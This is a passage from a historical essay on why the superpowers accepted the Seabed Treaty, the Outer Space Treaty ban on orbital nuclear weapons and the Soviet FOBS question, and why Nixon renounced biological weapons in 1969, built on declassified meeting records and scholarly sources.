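| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | US draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
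|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | All military uses | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities designed to store, test or use them |
| Where | Beyond 12 miles from the coast | Beyond 3 miles | Beyond 12 miles |
| Checking | All installations open to inspection by states that allowed the same | Observation only | Observation, then consultation, then the UN Security Council |

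The Soviet draft would have required the United States to give up SOSUS, a network of listening devices it was using to track Soviet submarines by their sound. The devices were fixed to the ocean floor and connected to the shore by cable, and Washington considered the network essential to its defence. The US draft did not restrict missile submarines or surveillance, as American diplomats told their allies, following instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969).

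In public the United States also argued that nobody could verify a complete ban on military activity. Seabed installations were multiplying, many lay in waters that some state claimed, and entering one at great depth would be dangerous and expensive for an observer. These difficulties were real, but the Joint Chiefs had a further reason to avoid inspection, which they gave in the April 1969 paper that Ware forwarded. The United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets had little or nothing there to inspect. An inspection article might therefore pressure the United States to reveal where its devices were and what they did.

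Ware admitted that this reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. Keeny and Halperin pointed out to the White House that it also left Washington in the odd position of wanting less inspection than Moscow offered. The reasoning that had favored inspection in Antarctica now weighed against it, because inspectors on the seabed would see much besides the banned weapon.

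The Soviet proposal required as little of Moscow as the American one did of Washington. On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union accepted a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, urged a quick reply, noting that the Soviets had given up a strong propaganda advantage. The Soviets kept their 12-mile limit, which most American allies also preferred, and asked to remove the word "fixed". The Chiefs had wanted that word to keep the option of using vehicles that crawl along the bottom, but the final text omits it.

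The Chiefs wanted the exempt coastal band to be three miles wide, which would have banned missiles from more of the seabed than the 12-mile limit did. They feared that accepting 12 miles here would weaken the American position in separate talks, where the United States would accept 12-mile territorial waters only in return for free passage through straits. They evidently cared more about getting ships through straits than about keeping a nine-mile strip of ocean floor for missiles.

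### Missiles on the bottom and missiles in submarines

By 1968 the US Navy had 41 submarines that each carried 16 nuclear missiles. A submarine is hard to find because it moves, while a launcher fixed to the seabed stays where it is after an enemy finds it. A seabed missile therefore needed some other advantage to be worth building, such as a lower price.

In May 1968 the government's senior arms control committee asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, which seabed systems the Pentagon was considering. He listed four, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*:

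- "ULM", a submarine platform for intercontinental missiles
- "Turtle", a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom
- "Sinbad", a three-part submersible whose middle section would stay in place
- "Rocksite", a set of tunnels for missiles in capsules

None of them was in the Pentagon's five-year programme. The first seems to be the concept that became the Trident submarine, which the treaty did not ban.

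The committee's scientists were discouraging. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, saw no appeal in putting strategic weapons in the deep ocean at that time, and worried about theft and accidental firing. Edward Wenk, who advised the White House on the oceans, noted that one small research submarine had cost $60 million and that a weapons system would cost far more. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called deployment futile.

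In June 1968, Nitze reported that officials on both sides of the argument accepted the Chiefs' point that geography gave the United States more use for seabed missiles than it gave the Soviet Union. Wheeler wanted the committee to consider that, over the next 20 years, improved Soviet weapons might make the ocean floor a desirable place for American missiles.

### Weak checks and contemporary critics

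The two superpowers submitted a joint draft in October 1969 and revised it three times after other governments objected. The UN General Assembly approved the final version on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained.

A party to the Seabed Treaty that suspects a breach may observe another state's activities, as long as it does not interfere. If doubts remain, the parties consult and may agree on further steps, including inspection. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, the last resort is the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. Small coastal states had no means of searching the deep ocean and doubted that they could check anything, but the treaty lets them ask another state for help.

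In 1968 American officials judged that they would probably detect a large deployment of weapons on the seabed but could miss a small one. The Joint Chiefs, who distrusted the treaty anyway, thought the means of detection inadequate. In Geneva the United States argued that no state would break the treaty for the sake of one or two weapons. For a weapon that adds little, this is the stronger argument, since a handful of seabed missiles would hardly have changed a balance in which each side had more than a thousand.

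Other critics complained that the treaty did too little. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation in Geneva for much of the 1960s and early 1970s, argued in her book *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers signed agreements that required little of them while their arms race went on. The seabed treaty fits her description. It banned missiles that neither side had deployed and did not restrict missile submarines or the sensors that hunted them. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency before Smith, had made a similar observation in 1968, but as a recommendation. He told the committee that non-armament was usually much easier than disarmament.

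As a partial concession to critics, Article V of the treaty committed the parties to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but they have agreed on none. According to NTI, the Conference on Disarmament, which succeeded the Geneva committee, considered further measures informally in 1992 and saw no need for another review conference.

### The cost on the seabed

The evidence that the United States gave up little is again strong. It does not depend on officials who wanted a treaty, because the Pentagon itself had agreed that the ban affected none of its plans. The lack of spending is also stronger evidence than usual, because in May 1968 Washington had not yet decided whether to propose a ban. The option that the Chiefs lost depended on technology that nobody had, so its value was small but probably not zero.

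The Soviet Union probably also gave up nothing it wanted in 1971, though this is not proven. The main evidence is its own first draft of the treaty, which would have banned every military use of the deep seabed. Proposing this would have been risky for a government that hoped to put missiles there, unless it was certain that Washington would refuse. Moscow did have reason to expect a refusal, because it knew about SOSUS, the American network of seabed listening devices. Geography also supports the conclusion that Moscow gave up nothing it wanted. Recent reports of a Russian seabed missile project do little to change that judgment, because they concern a different government with different enemies more than fifty years later.

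## Why did the superpowers agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit?

The superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before they made a similar promise about the seabed. In October 1963 they backed a UN resolution that called on all states to do so, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made the promise binding. Bombs in orbit had frightened people far more than missiles on the ocean floor. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American generals and novelists imagined bombs circling overhead. In August 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that the rockets that had put two cosmonauts in space could carry other loads anywhere on Earth.

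### Why a bomb in orbit is hard to use

A satellite 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) up travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in about 88 minutes. A bomb released from it has the same speed and keeps circling beside it until a rocket slows the bomb down. To make the bomb fall straight down, the rocket would have to cancel all of that speed, which would take an impractical amount of fuel. According to Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, explained to Congress in the late 1950s that a small push is enough if the bomb can descend over several thousand miles. But on such a long, shallow path, a small error at the start can make the bomb land far from its target.

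In July 1963 US intelligence agencies estimated that a Soviet rocket fired as an ordinary intercontinental missile could deliver at least as large a warhead as one used to put a bomb in orbit, with better accuracy and reliability. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), even a very large bomb exploded in orbit at 100 nautical miles would cause negligible blast and fallout on the ground, and its heat would not start fires. At about 45 kilometres it could set fire to a city in clear weather. To destroy anything by blast, the bomb had to come down to a few thousand feet, which required a heat shield and other equipment that left less weight for the warhead.

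The agencies thought half of the orbital warheads would land within 5 to 10 nautical miles of their targets, and that the Soviets would need at least a year of tests to be sure of even that accuracy. A weapon that inaccurate could threaten cities but not missile silos.

Timing was another problem. A missile in a silo is always within range of its target, but a satellite can attack only targets near its track. The Earth turns about 22 degrees during each orbit, so at the equator each pass is about 2,500 kilometres west of the last. The agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would need 80 to 200 satellites in orbit to hit 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two, or about eight per target.

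The agencies also expected a nuclear-armed satellite to last between a week and several months, depending on its altitude. If controllers lost contact with it, it would eventually fall somewhere nobody could predict.

All this made orbital bombs expensive. The estimate gives these costs in dollars of the time:

| Soviet force | Initial cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite always in orbit, existing hardware | About $50 million per satellite | $100 million or more |
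| 5–10 satellites always in orbit, existing hardware | About $1 billion | $0.5–1 billion |
| 10–25 advanced satellites | About $2 billion for development, then $0.5–1.5 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| 80–200 advanced satellites | $2–3 billion for development, then $4–12 billion | $4–12 billion |

The Soviet Union was then spending $6–6.5 billion a year on all its long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines, excluding research. Keeping 5 to 10 inaccurate bombs in orbit would have added 8 to 17 percent to that. Over five years, a force of 10 to 25 orbital bombs would have cost more than five times as much as the same number of missiles in hardened silos with warheads of the same size.

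These figures were guesses, since the agencies had no direct evidence of Soviet plans and based the larger sums on American experience. The agencies also saw that a bomb in orbit might frighten people in a way that missiles did not. They thought Moscow might launch one for show, but put the chance of this in the next year or two at less than even.

American officials had reached the same conclusion about an American weapon, which is better evidence of what the United States gave up. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers told the public that satellites would make clumsy bombers. The Pentagon's research office later argued that orbital weapons would be more expensive, less accurate, less reliable and harder to control than ordinary missiles, according to the case study *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*.

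### From a speech to a treaty

In the spring of 1962 Canada surprised Washington by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Both superpowers had said they would accept one, but only as part of general disarmament, which nobody expected soon. On 26 May President Kennedy ordered a review of the American position in all negotiations about space because of the "great national security importance" of satellites that photographed the Soviet Union, according to the text in FAS's *National Security Action Memorandums*. The review committee first advised firm opposition to a separate ban because Canada's proposal included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether the two sides could simply declare their intentions and monitor each other by their own means.

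On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in South Bend, Indiana, that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. The speech was part of a publicity campaign for the American space programme, so it is weaker evidence than the private papers. Still, his department would have owned the weapons, and he rejected the idea thirteen months before the UN resolution.

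Kennedy approved a separate ban on 2 October, after reading the Joint Chiefs' comments, and *National Security Action Memorandum No. 192* (Kaysen, 1962) informed the departments. Two weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, American officials raised the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He wanted the United States to give up its bases in Europe and Asia in return. By September 1963 the crisis was over and the superpowers had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, and this time he did not mention the bases.

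The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records how senior officials settled the American terms. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not want a formal treaty, and Kennedy sent word that a UN resolution would avoid trouble with Congress. Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, warned that if the resolution copied the test ban's language too closely, it would be hard to explain why it was not a treaty as well.

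Nobody at the meeting asked for inspections, and the Joint Chiefs opposed accepting any. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained that the United States could manage without them because few objects were in orbit, so 100 to 500 more would be reason to worry. The July estimate supports him. A force large enough to matter could not have been hidden, and the agencies expected to see tests of it at least a year or two ahead.

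The Joint Chiefs asked for one exception. They preferred "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because they hoped to keep the right to orbit small nuclear weapons that could destroy missiles. Paul Nitze, speaking for the Pentagon, admitted that no one had a clear idea why this was necessary. Rusk replied that everyone would take "weapons of mass destruction" to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not agree to that, it had better stay out of the agreement. The Chiefs' representative gave way.

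The next day Kennedy told reporters that the arrangement was "not an agreement" and that the United States would keep nuclear weapons out of orbit whatever the Soviet Union did. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The nonbinding resolution called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or anywhere else in space.

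US officials understood that they had committed themselves to little. The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written from the perspective of 1963, recommended keeping nuclear weapons out of space as long as the Soviet Union did the same, while continuing research. If the United States invented an orbital weapon that would radically change the military situation in its favour, the government should consider deploying it unless a binding agreement prohibited it.

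The Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967, was such an agreement. Its main purpose was to give every state free access to space, which President Johnson personally wanted to put into law, according to Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. Under Article IV, the parties undertake:

- not to place in orbit around the Earth any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction
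- not to install such weapons on celestial bodies
- not to station them in space in any other manner

The article also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It does not cover missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, conventional weapons in orbit, or most weapons for destroying satellites. During the Senate hearings, the Joint Chiefs only mildly wished for better means of inspection.

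### Objections to the ban

The Joint Chiefs had resisted much harder in 1962. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, that a ban would hamper other military work in space, and that it would set a bad precedent for arms control without inspections. They also feared that the Soviet Union would secretly develop an orbital weapon while the United States held back. As with the seabed, they were defending a future option rather than a current plan. A secret Soviet lead would have mattered only to the extent that the weapon was good, and the intelligence agencies did not think it was.

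The Air Force wanted more than the option of putting weapons in orbit. In 1958 Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt pressed for immediate research on bombing from orbit. Around the same time, the Air Force's missile division in Los Angeles began studies, most of them still secret, with titles such as *Strategic Orbital System* and *Earth Satellite Weapon System*. The Air Force also planned a version of its Dyna-Soar spaceplane with a bomb bay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005), but the Pentagon cancelled the aircraft before its first test.

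These studies show that part of the military wanted the weapon, although the Air Force also wanted a role in space, where the civilian agency NASA was taking over human flight. The government never paid for more than studies. In 1958 Donald Quarles, then deputy secretary of defence, refused the generals' request and forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans. That was four years before Canada proposed the ban, so the prospect of a treaty cannot explain his decision. Even so, early in 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that he wanted to be able to put a warhead in space quickly if a military advantage appeared.

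The economist and nuclear deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling made a different objection in a chapter on bombardment satellites in Goldsen's *Outer space in world politics* (1963). He called the public outcry against the satellites "intellectual laziness". He argued that people had made a ban a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament, and had stopped asking whether the weapon was harmful. He compared them to someone who gives up smoking for his health and sticks to it after learning that smoking is good for him. Schelling did not expect satellites to replace bombers, missiles or submarines. But he thought they might make war less likely, because an attacker who also had to destroy satellites would be less sure that a surprise attack would succeed.

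Schelling's argument does not require the orbital bomb to be better than a missile, and it would apply to both superpowers. If he was right, the ban made each of them less safe, by an amount that depended on what other forces could survive an attack. The United States was already building submarines that could survive one, partly because an enemy cannot predict a submarine's path as it can a satellite's, so the loss of safety was probably small. The US arms control agency also thought that satellites would lead to anti-satellite weapons and then to ways of defeating those, which it called a "grim game".

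### What Washington wanted in return

The Americans cared much more about reconnaissance satellites than about orbital bombs. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and the United States depended on photographs from space to count its missiles. Soviet diplomats attacked these satellites at the UN as spying, and the CIA feared that they would attach a ban on them to any agreement about bombs. Kennedy therefore wanted to persuade other governments that a military satellite was not necessarily aggressive. Renouncing orbital bombs helped, because Washington could then point to satellites carrying bombs as plainly aggressive and say that it had none.

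By the summer of 1963 the Soviet objections had faded. At the October meeting Rusk said the Soviets seemed to be "tacitly accepting reconnaissance activities" and carrying out their own. The CIA's representative replied that reconnaissance had been his agency's only problem with the ban.

The ban was probably only part of the reason the Soviet Union dropped its objections to spy satellites. It had begun to benefit from its own, which gave it a reason to do so even without the ban. Buono adds that Soviet leaders were slowly realising that secrecy harmed them, because it led Americans to overestimate their strength. But the resolution condemned nuclear weapons in orbit and did not mention spy satellites, which made it easier for Moscow to change its position without saying so. In return, the United States gave up a weapon that its own experts did not want.

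The United States also kept a hedge against Soviet cheating. In 1962 and 1963 the Pentagon approved two kinds of nuclear-armed missile, based on Pacific islands, that could destroy satellites in low orbit. The last of them stayed in service until 1975. Their serious drawback was that the radiation could damage American satellites too. The United States had discovered this in July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation damaged at least six satellites, including American ones. A nuclear weapon in space could therefore do great harm to satellites even if it did little to the ground, and Russia's reported nuclear-armed satellite would be used for this purpose.

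### A fraction of an orbit

While its diplomats discussed the ban, the Soviet Union was developing a missile that used an orbit for a different purpose. Three Soviet design teams began work on such missiles in the early 1960s, and the army chose the R-36-O, a 180-ton rocket designed by Mikhail Yangel. Americans called the weapon a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS.

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls back in an arc, but a FOBS missile entered orbit at about 160 kilometres. Before it completed one orbit, a rocket slowed it down, and the warhead fell on its target about three minutes later. McNamara described this sequence to reporters on 3 November 1967 (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, LBJ Library, 1967).

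The low path helped the missile avoid radar. Radar beams travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything that is far away and low. A station at sea level can detect an object 1,300 kilometres up from about 4,300 kilometres away, but an object 160 kilometres up only from about 1,400 kilometres away. A missile in orbit covers that distance in three minutes. The main American warning radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, also faced north. A missile in orbit has no limit on its range, so it could fly over the South Pole and arrive from behind them.

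McNamara thought the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) was meant for attacking American bomber bases. The United States had 500 to 600 long-range bombers on roughly 40 bases, and the crews on alert needed about fifteen minutes' warning to take off. A faster or stealthier missile had no advantage against cities, which cannot move, and FOBS was too inaccurate to destroy missile silos. By Western estimates, it carried only one to three megatons and could miss by several kilometres.

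The United States had considered building a FOBS some years earlier and decided against it. It had also prepared a defence using new over-the-horizon radars, which detected missiles soon after launch. McNamara expected them to restore about fifteen minutes of warning. They were due to be fully working by February 1968, before the Soviet missile entered service.

### Was it legal?

The Outer Space Treaty had entered into force on 10 October 1967, less than four weeks before McNamara's press conference. When a reporter asked about the superpowers' agreement on weapons in space, McNamara answered that the Soviet Union had promised not to place warheads in "full orbit". FOBS made only a fraction of an orbit, so he saw no violation.

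Edward Welsh, who headed the staff of the president's space council, objected the next day. He wrote that Article IV does not contain the phrase "full orbit", and that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it is brought down early. Welsh was right about the physics, because a FOBS warhead would have kept circling the Earth if its braking rocket had failed to fire.

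Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, agreed with McNamara's conclusion but not his reasoning. There was no sign that the test missiles carried nuclear warheads, and the treaty banned the weapons but not tests of rockets that could carry them. He also argued that its drafters had meant to prevent states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, and had avoided the subject of missiles that would pass through space only in a war. Keeny advised officials to play down the difference between a full and a partial orbit, because the Soviet rocket could clearly complete several orbits.

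A few days later, the State Department told its embassies to say that even a test with a live warhead would not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In the same cable, now in the LBJ Library, the department added that the treaty would not stop the United States from building a FOBS if it ever wanted one. So Washington had its own reason to read Article IV narrowly. It may also have wanted to protect the month-old treaty, since Keeny worried that accusations nobody could prove would discredit it.

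The legal question made little practical difference, because a FOBS missile sat in its silo like any other and would have put a warhead into orbit only during a nuclear attack, when the treaty would no longer have mattered.

### The part worth keeping

A state might want an orbital bomb because it can stay overhead as a constant threat and approach from any direction. Staying overhead had the greater drawbacks, because it required many satellites, exposed them to attack and alarmed the rest of the world. The Soviet Union gave up keeping bombs overhead but built a weapon that could approach from any direction, which was useful against bombers.

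The published documents do not show that Soviet diplomats chose the words "place in orbit" to protect Yangel's missile, although the dates allow it, since his project won approval in April 1962, well before Gromyko's offer. American officials also had warning of the gap. The July 1963 estimate predicted that the Soviet Union could develop a fractional-orbit weapon between 1965 and 1970, yet the Americans accepted wording that, by their own later reading, allowed such a weapon. Neither government seems to have wanted a ban that covered every use of an orbit, partly because ordinary missiles also travel through space.

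FOBS also suggests that the Soviet Union gave up little by signing the treaty. After two failures in 1966, it carried out nine tests between January and October 1967, most of them after it had signed. It put its first regiment on alert on 25 August 1969, and eventually had 18 silos near the Tyuratam launch site in Kazakhstan, according to FAS's *R-36O / SL-X-?*. Article IV evidently did not make it cancel FOBS, and there is little reason to think it wanted the full-orbit weapon that it renounced. The R-36-O could have circled the Earth several times before attacking, but as McNamara pointed out, that would only have given the Americans more warning and more time to shoot it down.

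The Soviet orbital missile, FOBS, lost most of its value during the 1970s. Soviet submarines could fire from close to the American coast, which was a better way to surprise a bomber base. The United States then built large radars in Massachusetts and California to watch for missiles from the sea, and these also covered approaches that FOBS had relied on. Gyűrösi (2010) points out in *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program* that newer versions of the R-36 carried several warheads, while the orbital version carried only one and took longer to arrive.

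The superpowers banned fractional orbital missiles in the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of its 18 silos for these missiles and convert the other six. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments broadly followed its terms, and the last of the missiles went off duty in early 1983. SALT II required more of the Soviet Union than Article IV had, because the Soviet Union had to dismantle working weapons. But it had only 18 of these missiles in a force of more than a thousand, and by then it had better ways to do their job. Because SALT II never entered into force, its ban does not bind anyone who builds a newer orbital missile.

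## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

In 1969 the United States had a stockpile of biological weapons to give up, whereas neither superpower had a bomb in orbit or a missile on the seabed. It had started its biological weapons programme in 1942 and built a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas in 1953. According to *Biological warfare* (2000), a book review by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, it had loaded germs into several kinds of munitions by the late 1960s. President Richard Nixon renounced the whole arsenal on 25 November 1969. No treaty required him to, and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same.

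The spending record suggests that states gave up nothing by accepting the seabed and orbital bans, but that the United States did give up something when it renounced biological weapons. Washington may have stopped wanting these weapons by 1969, however, and the evidence on this question is unusually good. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of the secret meetings at which officials argued over the weapons' value.

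### Laird's request

The review began on 30 April 1969, when Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, sent a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Laird asked him to start a study of chemical and biological weapons immediately, because Laird expected criticism of them to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) contains the memorandum and 25 other documents on the decision.

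Laird had good reason to expect trouble. In 1967 thousands of scientists had petitioned President Johnson against the American programmes. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep. American forces in Vietnam were spraying herbicides and using tear gas, which many governments thought violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a ban on the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. In the summer of 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million the Pentagon had requested for offensive research on chemical and biological weapons (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). In August, amendments to a defence bill restricted open-air tests and required the Pentagon to report its spending to Congress twice a year.

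Congress was already cutting the biological weapons programme when Nixon gave it up. Without his decision, the programme would probably have continued, but with less money and more supervision.

Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. The staff of the National Security Council found that the government had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the papers. By November the agencies had reduced the biological part to four options:

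- keep both lethal weapons and incapacitating ones, which make people ill for some days but usually do not kill them
- keep only the incapacitating weapons
- keep only research, for both attack and defence
- keep only research for defence, with enough work on attack to guard against surprise

Kissinger told Nixon on 17 November that every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the fourth option, and he recommended it.

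### Slow, uncertain and redundant

That summer, a panel of the President's science advisers had also recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept the recommendations and publicise them widely, because the government's inconsistency had left people sceptical and cynical. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

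Officials' main complaint was that germs act slowly. DuBridge told the National Security Council on 18 November that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent, and a retaliatory attack another two. Germs were therefore a poor way to punish an enemy, and other weapons would probably have decided the war in the meantime. Kissinger had described the same delays at a meeting of senior officials on 30 October, saying that the victim would need time to notice the attack and strike back, and that the counterattack would then take more time to work.

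The advisers also thought the weapons' effects were too uncertain. DuBridge said that nobody knew how the germs would spread or whether they would start epidemics. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, thought commanders would rarely choose biological weapons, because they could not predict how people would respond. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might cross into Eastern Europe. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that the authorities could prepare the population.

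The incapacitating weapons also drew criticism. Vannoy admitted that they would kill some children, old people and invalids. Kissinger told the council that the American version was "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

The United States gave up biological weapons mainly because it had nuclear weapons. Ronald Spiers, the State Department official in charge of the study, could imagine a war in which the United States used biological weapons first, but thought it would be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why it would then need biological weapons. Vannoy answered that it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted.

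### The Joint Chiefs' case

The Chiefs mainly argued that the programme was a cheap deterrent. General Wheeler, their chairman, told the council that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, when the Pentagon was spending about $80 billion. The plant at Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years. No other Western country had such a programme. And since the United States could not tell what the Soviet Union was doing, giving up the means to respond might lead to catastrophe.

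Wheeler also argued that if an enemy used biological weapons and the United States had none, it would have to respond with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, and nuclear retaliation might lead to a general nuclear war. Vannoy worried that if the superpowers later agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union might have a strong biological force that the United States could not match.

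Vannoy's argument was good in principle, because a weapon is redundant only while its substitute remains. The SALT negotiations had opened in Helsinki the day before the council met. But the first SALT agreement limited nuclear forces only slightly, so nuclear weapons could still substitute for biological ones.

The programme's low cost is ambiguous evidence. The United States would save almost nothing by closing it, as the Chiefs said, but the services had also chosen to spend very little on it. Wheeler told the council that the stockpile amounted to pounds rather than tons, and Vannoy had said in October that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. Kissinger said the programme's low priority was a form of tacit arms control.

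### How Wheeler gave way

The council met for an hour and three quarters on the afternoon of 18 November. Nixon opened by calling it "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had come prepared to say that the agency knew very little about Soviet capabilities and intentions. Wheeler then set out the Chiefs' case. A few minutes later, after DuBridge had questioned the value of retaliating with germs, Wheeler said, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]." He would accept a minimal defensive research programme, close to the option everyone else preferred.

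Wheeler's remark is the best evidence that the United States lost little, because he was conceding a point against his own side, in secret, before the decision. The remark also reflected the services' interests. Only the Army, which ran the biological programme, had a strong interest in it, so the Chiefs as a group had little reason to defend it.

The remark may have been tactical. Wheeler surely knew that he was alone, since Laird had told Kissinger that morning that he did not regard biological warfare as strategic. Wheeler may have conceded biological weapons to save the chemical weapons he cared about more. Even so, the remark indicates how the Chiefs ranked the two, because he would have given up the weapon he valued less.

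The council also knew too little about the Soviet Union to treat this as an assurance problem. Vannoy had told the October meeting that without inspectors the United States could not detect biological production abroad, and the CIA's representative agreed. Nixon was still able to renounce the weapons because nearly everyone in the room thought matching a Soviet arsenal would bring little benefit.

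### What Nixon expected to gain

Laird wanted above all to protect chemical weapons, which he thought were necessary for deterrence. He complained to the council that the study had grouped them with biological weapons, leading people who opposed biological warfare to oppose chemical warfare too. "We are on the verge of losing our CW capability," he said, but "BW does not have a deterrent quality." DuBridge agreed about the chemical deterrent, and Nixon said the two kinds of weapon should be separated.

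The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried out the decision, begins by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare" and telling officials to refer separately to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. The United States kept its chemical weapons, including the stocks in Germany, for deterrence and retaliation, and promised only not to use them first. The separation worked less well than Laird hoped, because Congress and the public kept linking the two kinds of weapon and resisted new chemical weapons for years.

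Nixon also wanted to keep using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate for ratification, but with a statement that the United States did not think it covered either. "We need tear gas and will use it," he told the council. Wright sees the whole decision partly as a compromise. Nixon satisfied some of his critics by giving up the weapons with the least military use, and he kept the ones he was using. That reading fits the minutes well, but the critics were not satisfied. In the same month, Sweden introduced a UN resolution affirming that the Protocol covered any chemical agent that harms people, animals or plants. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. In December DuBridge advised Kissinger that the government still needed an answer for people who objected to tear gas and herbicides.

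Some analysts think Nixon was trying to discourage other countries from acquiring biological weapons. These weapons are much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so their spread would help weak states against strong ones. In October 1969 Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, told a symposium at the National Academy of Sciences that the United States had a strong incentive to discourage the spread of chemical and biological weapons, because it would lose part of the advantage from its nuclear and conventional forces if many countries acquired them. Wright thinks this may have been the decisive reason. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, also finds it plausible, and describes Nixon's statement as a misleading attempt to persuade poorer states that the weapons were not worth the effort.

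The minutes give this theory little support. At the October meeting Kissinger asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones. Everyone agreed that they could, but nobody concluded that Washington should set an example, and nobody raised the idea on 18 November either. Officials may have taken the point for granted, or Swyter's argument may have reached the White House by another route. If Nixon meant to mislead, his public statement is poor evidence of what he thought the weapons were worth. But his advisers also played the weapons down in secret meetings, where they had no foreign audience to deceive.

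Nixon's wish for public credit is much better documented. He told the council that he wanted a positive statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership. On 25 November he briefed members of Congress over breakfast at the White House and then spoke to the press. According to the diary of H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the decision and other achievements, to make the point that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed it. He thought the briefing would give "our house liberals something to think about". According to Time's *Defense*, Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument", but Secretary of State William Rogers had summed up the council's discussion by saying there was "not really much disagreement".

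Giving up biological weapons also made it easier for the United States to support a treaty banning them. In July 1969 Britain had proposed a convention that would ban the weapons but would not provide for routine inspections, and American officials had always objected to arms agreements they could not verify. At the October meeting Richard Pedersen of the State Department pointed out that if the United States gave up the weapons on its own, it could then support the treaty for whatever benefit it offered. Kissinger thought they should offer this as an argument for the British draft "if we are moving in that direction anyhow". Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in his statement, and by 1972, after many changes, it had become the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had stopped wanting the weapons before it agreed to the treaty, so its later compliance is weak evidence of the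 treaty's effect on it.

### The toxin decision

Nixon's statement did not mention toxins, the poisons that living organisms make, and the omission started an argument. That argument is a harder test of the view that the United States gave up nothing it wanted, because this time the Pentagon wanted to keep something.

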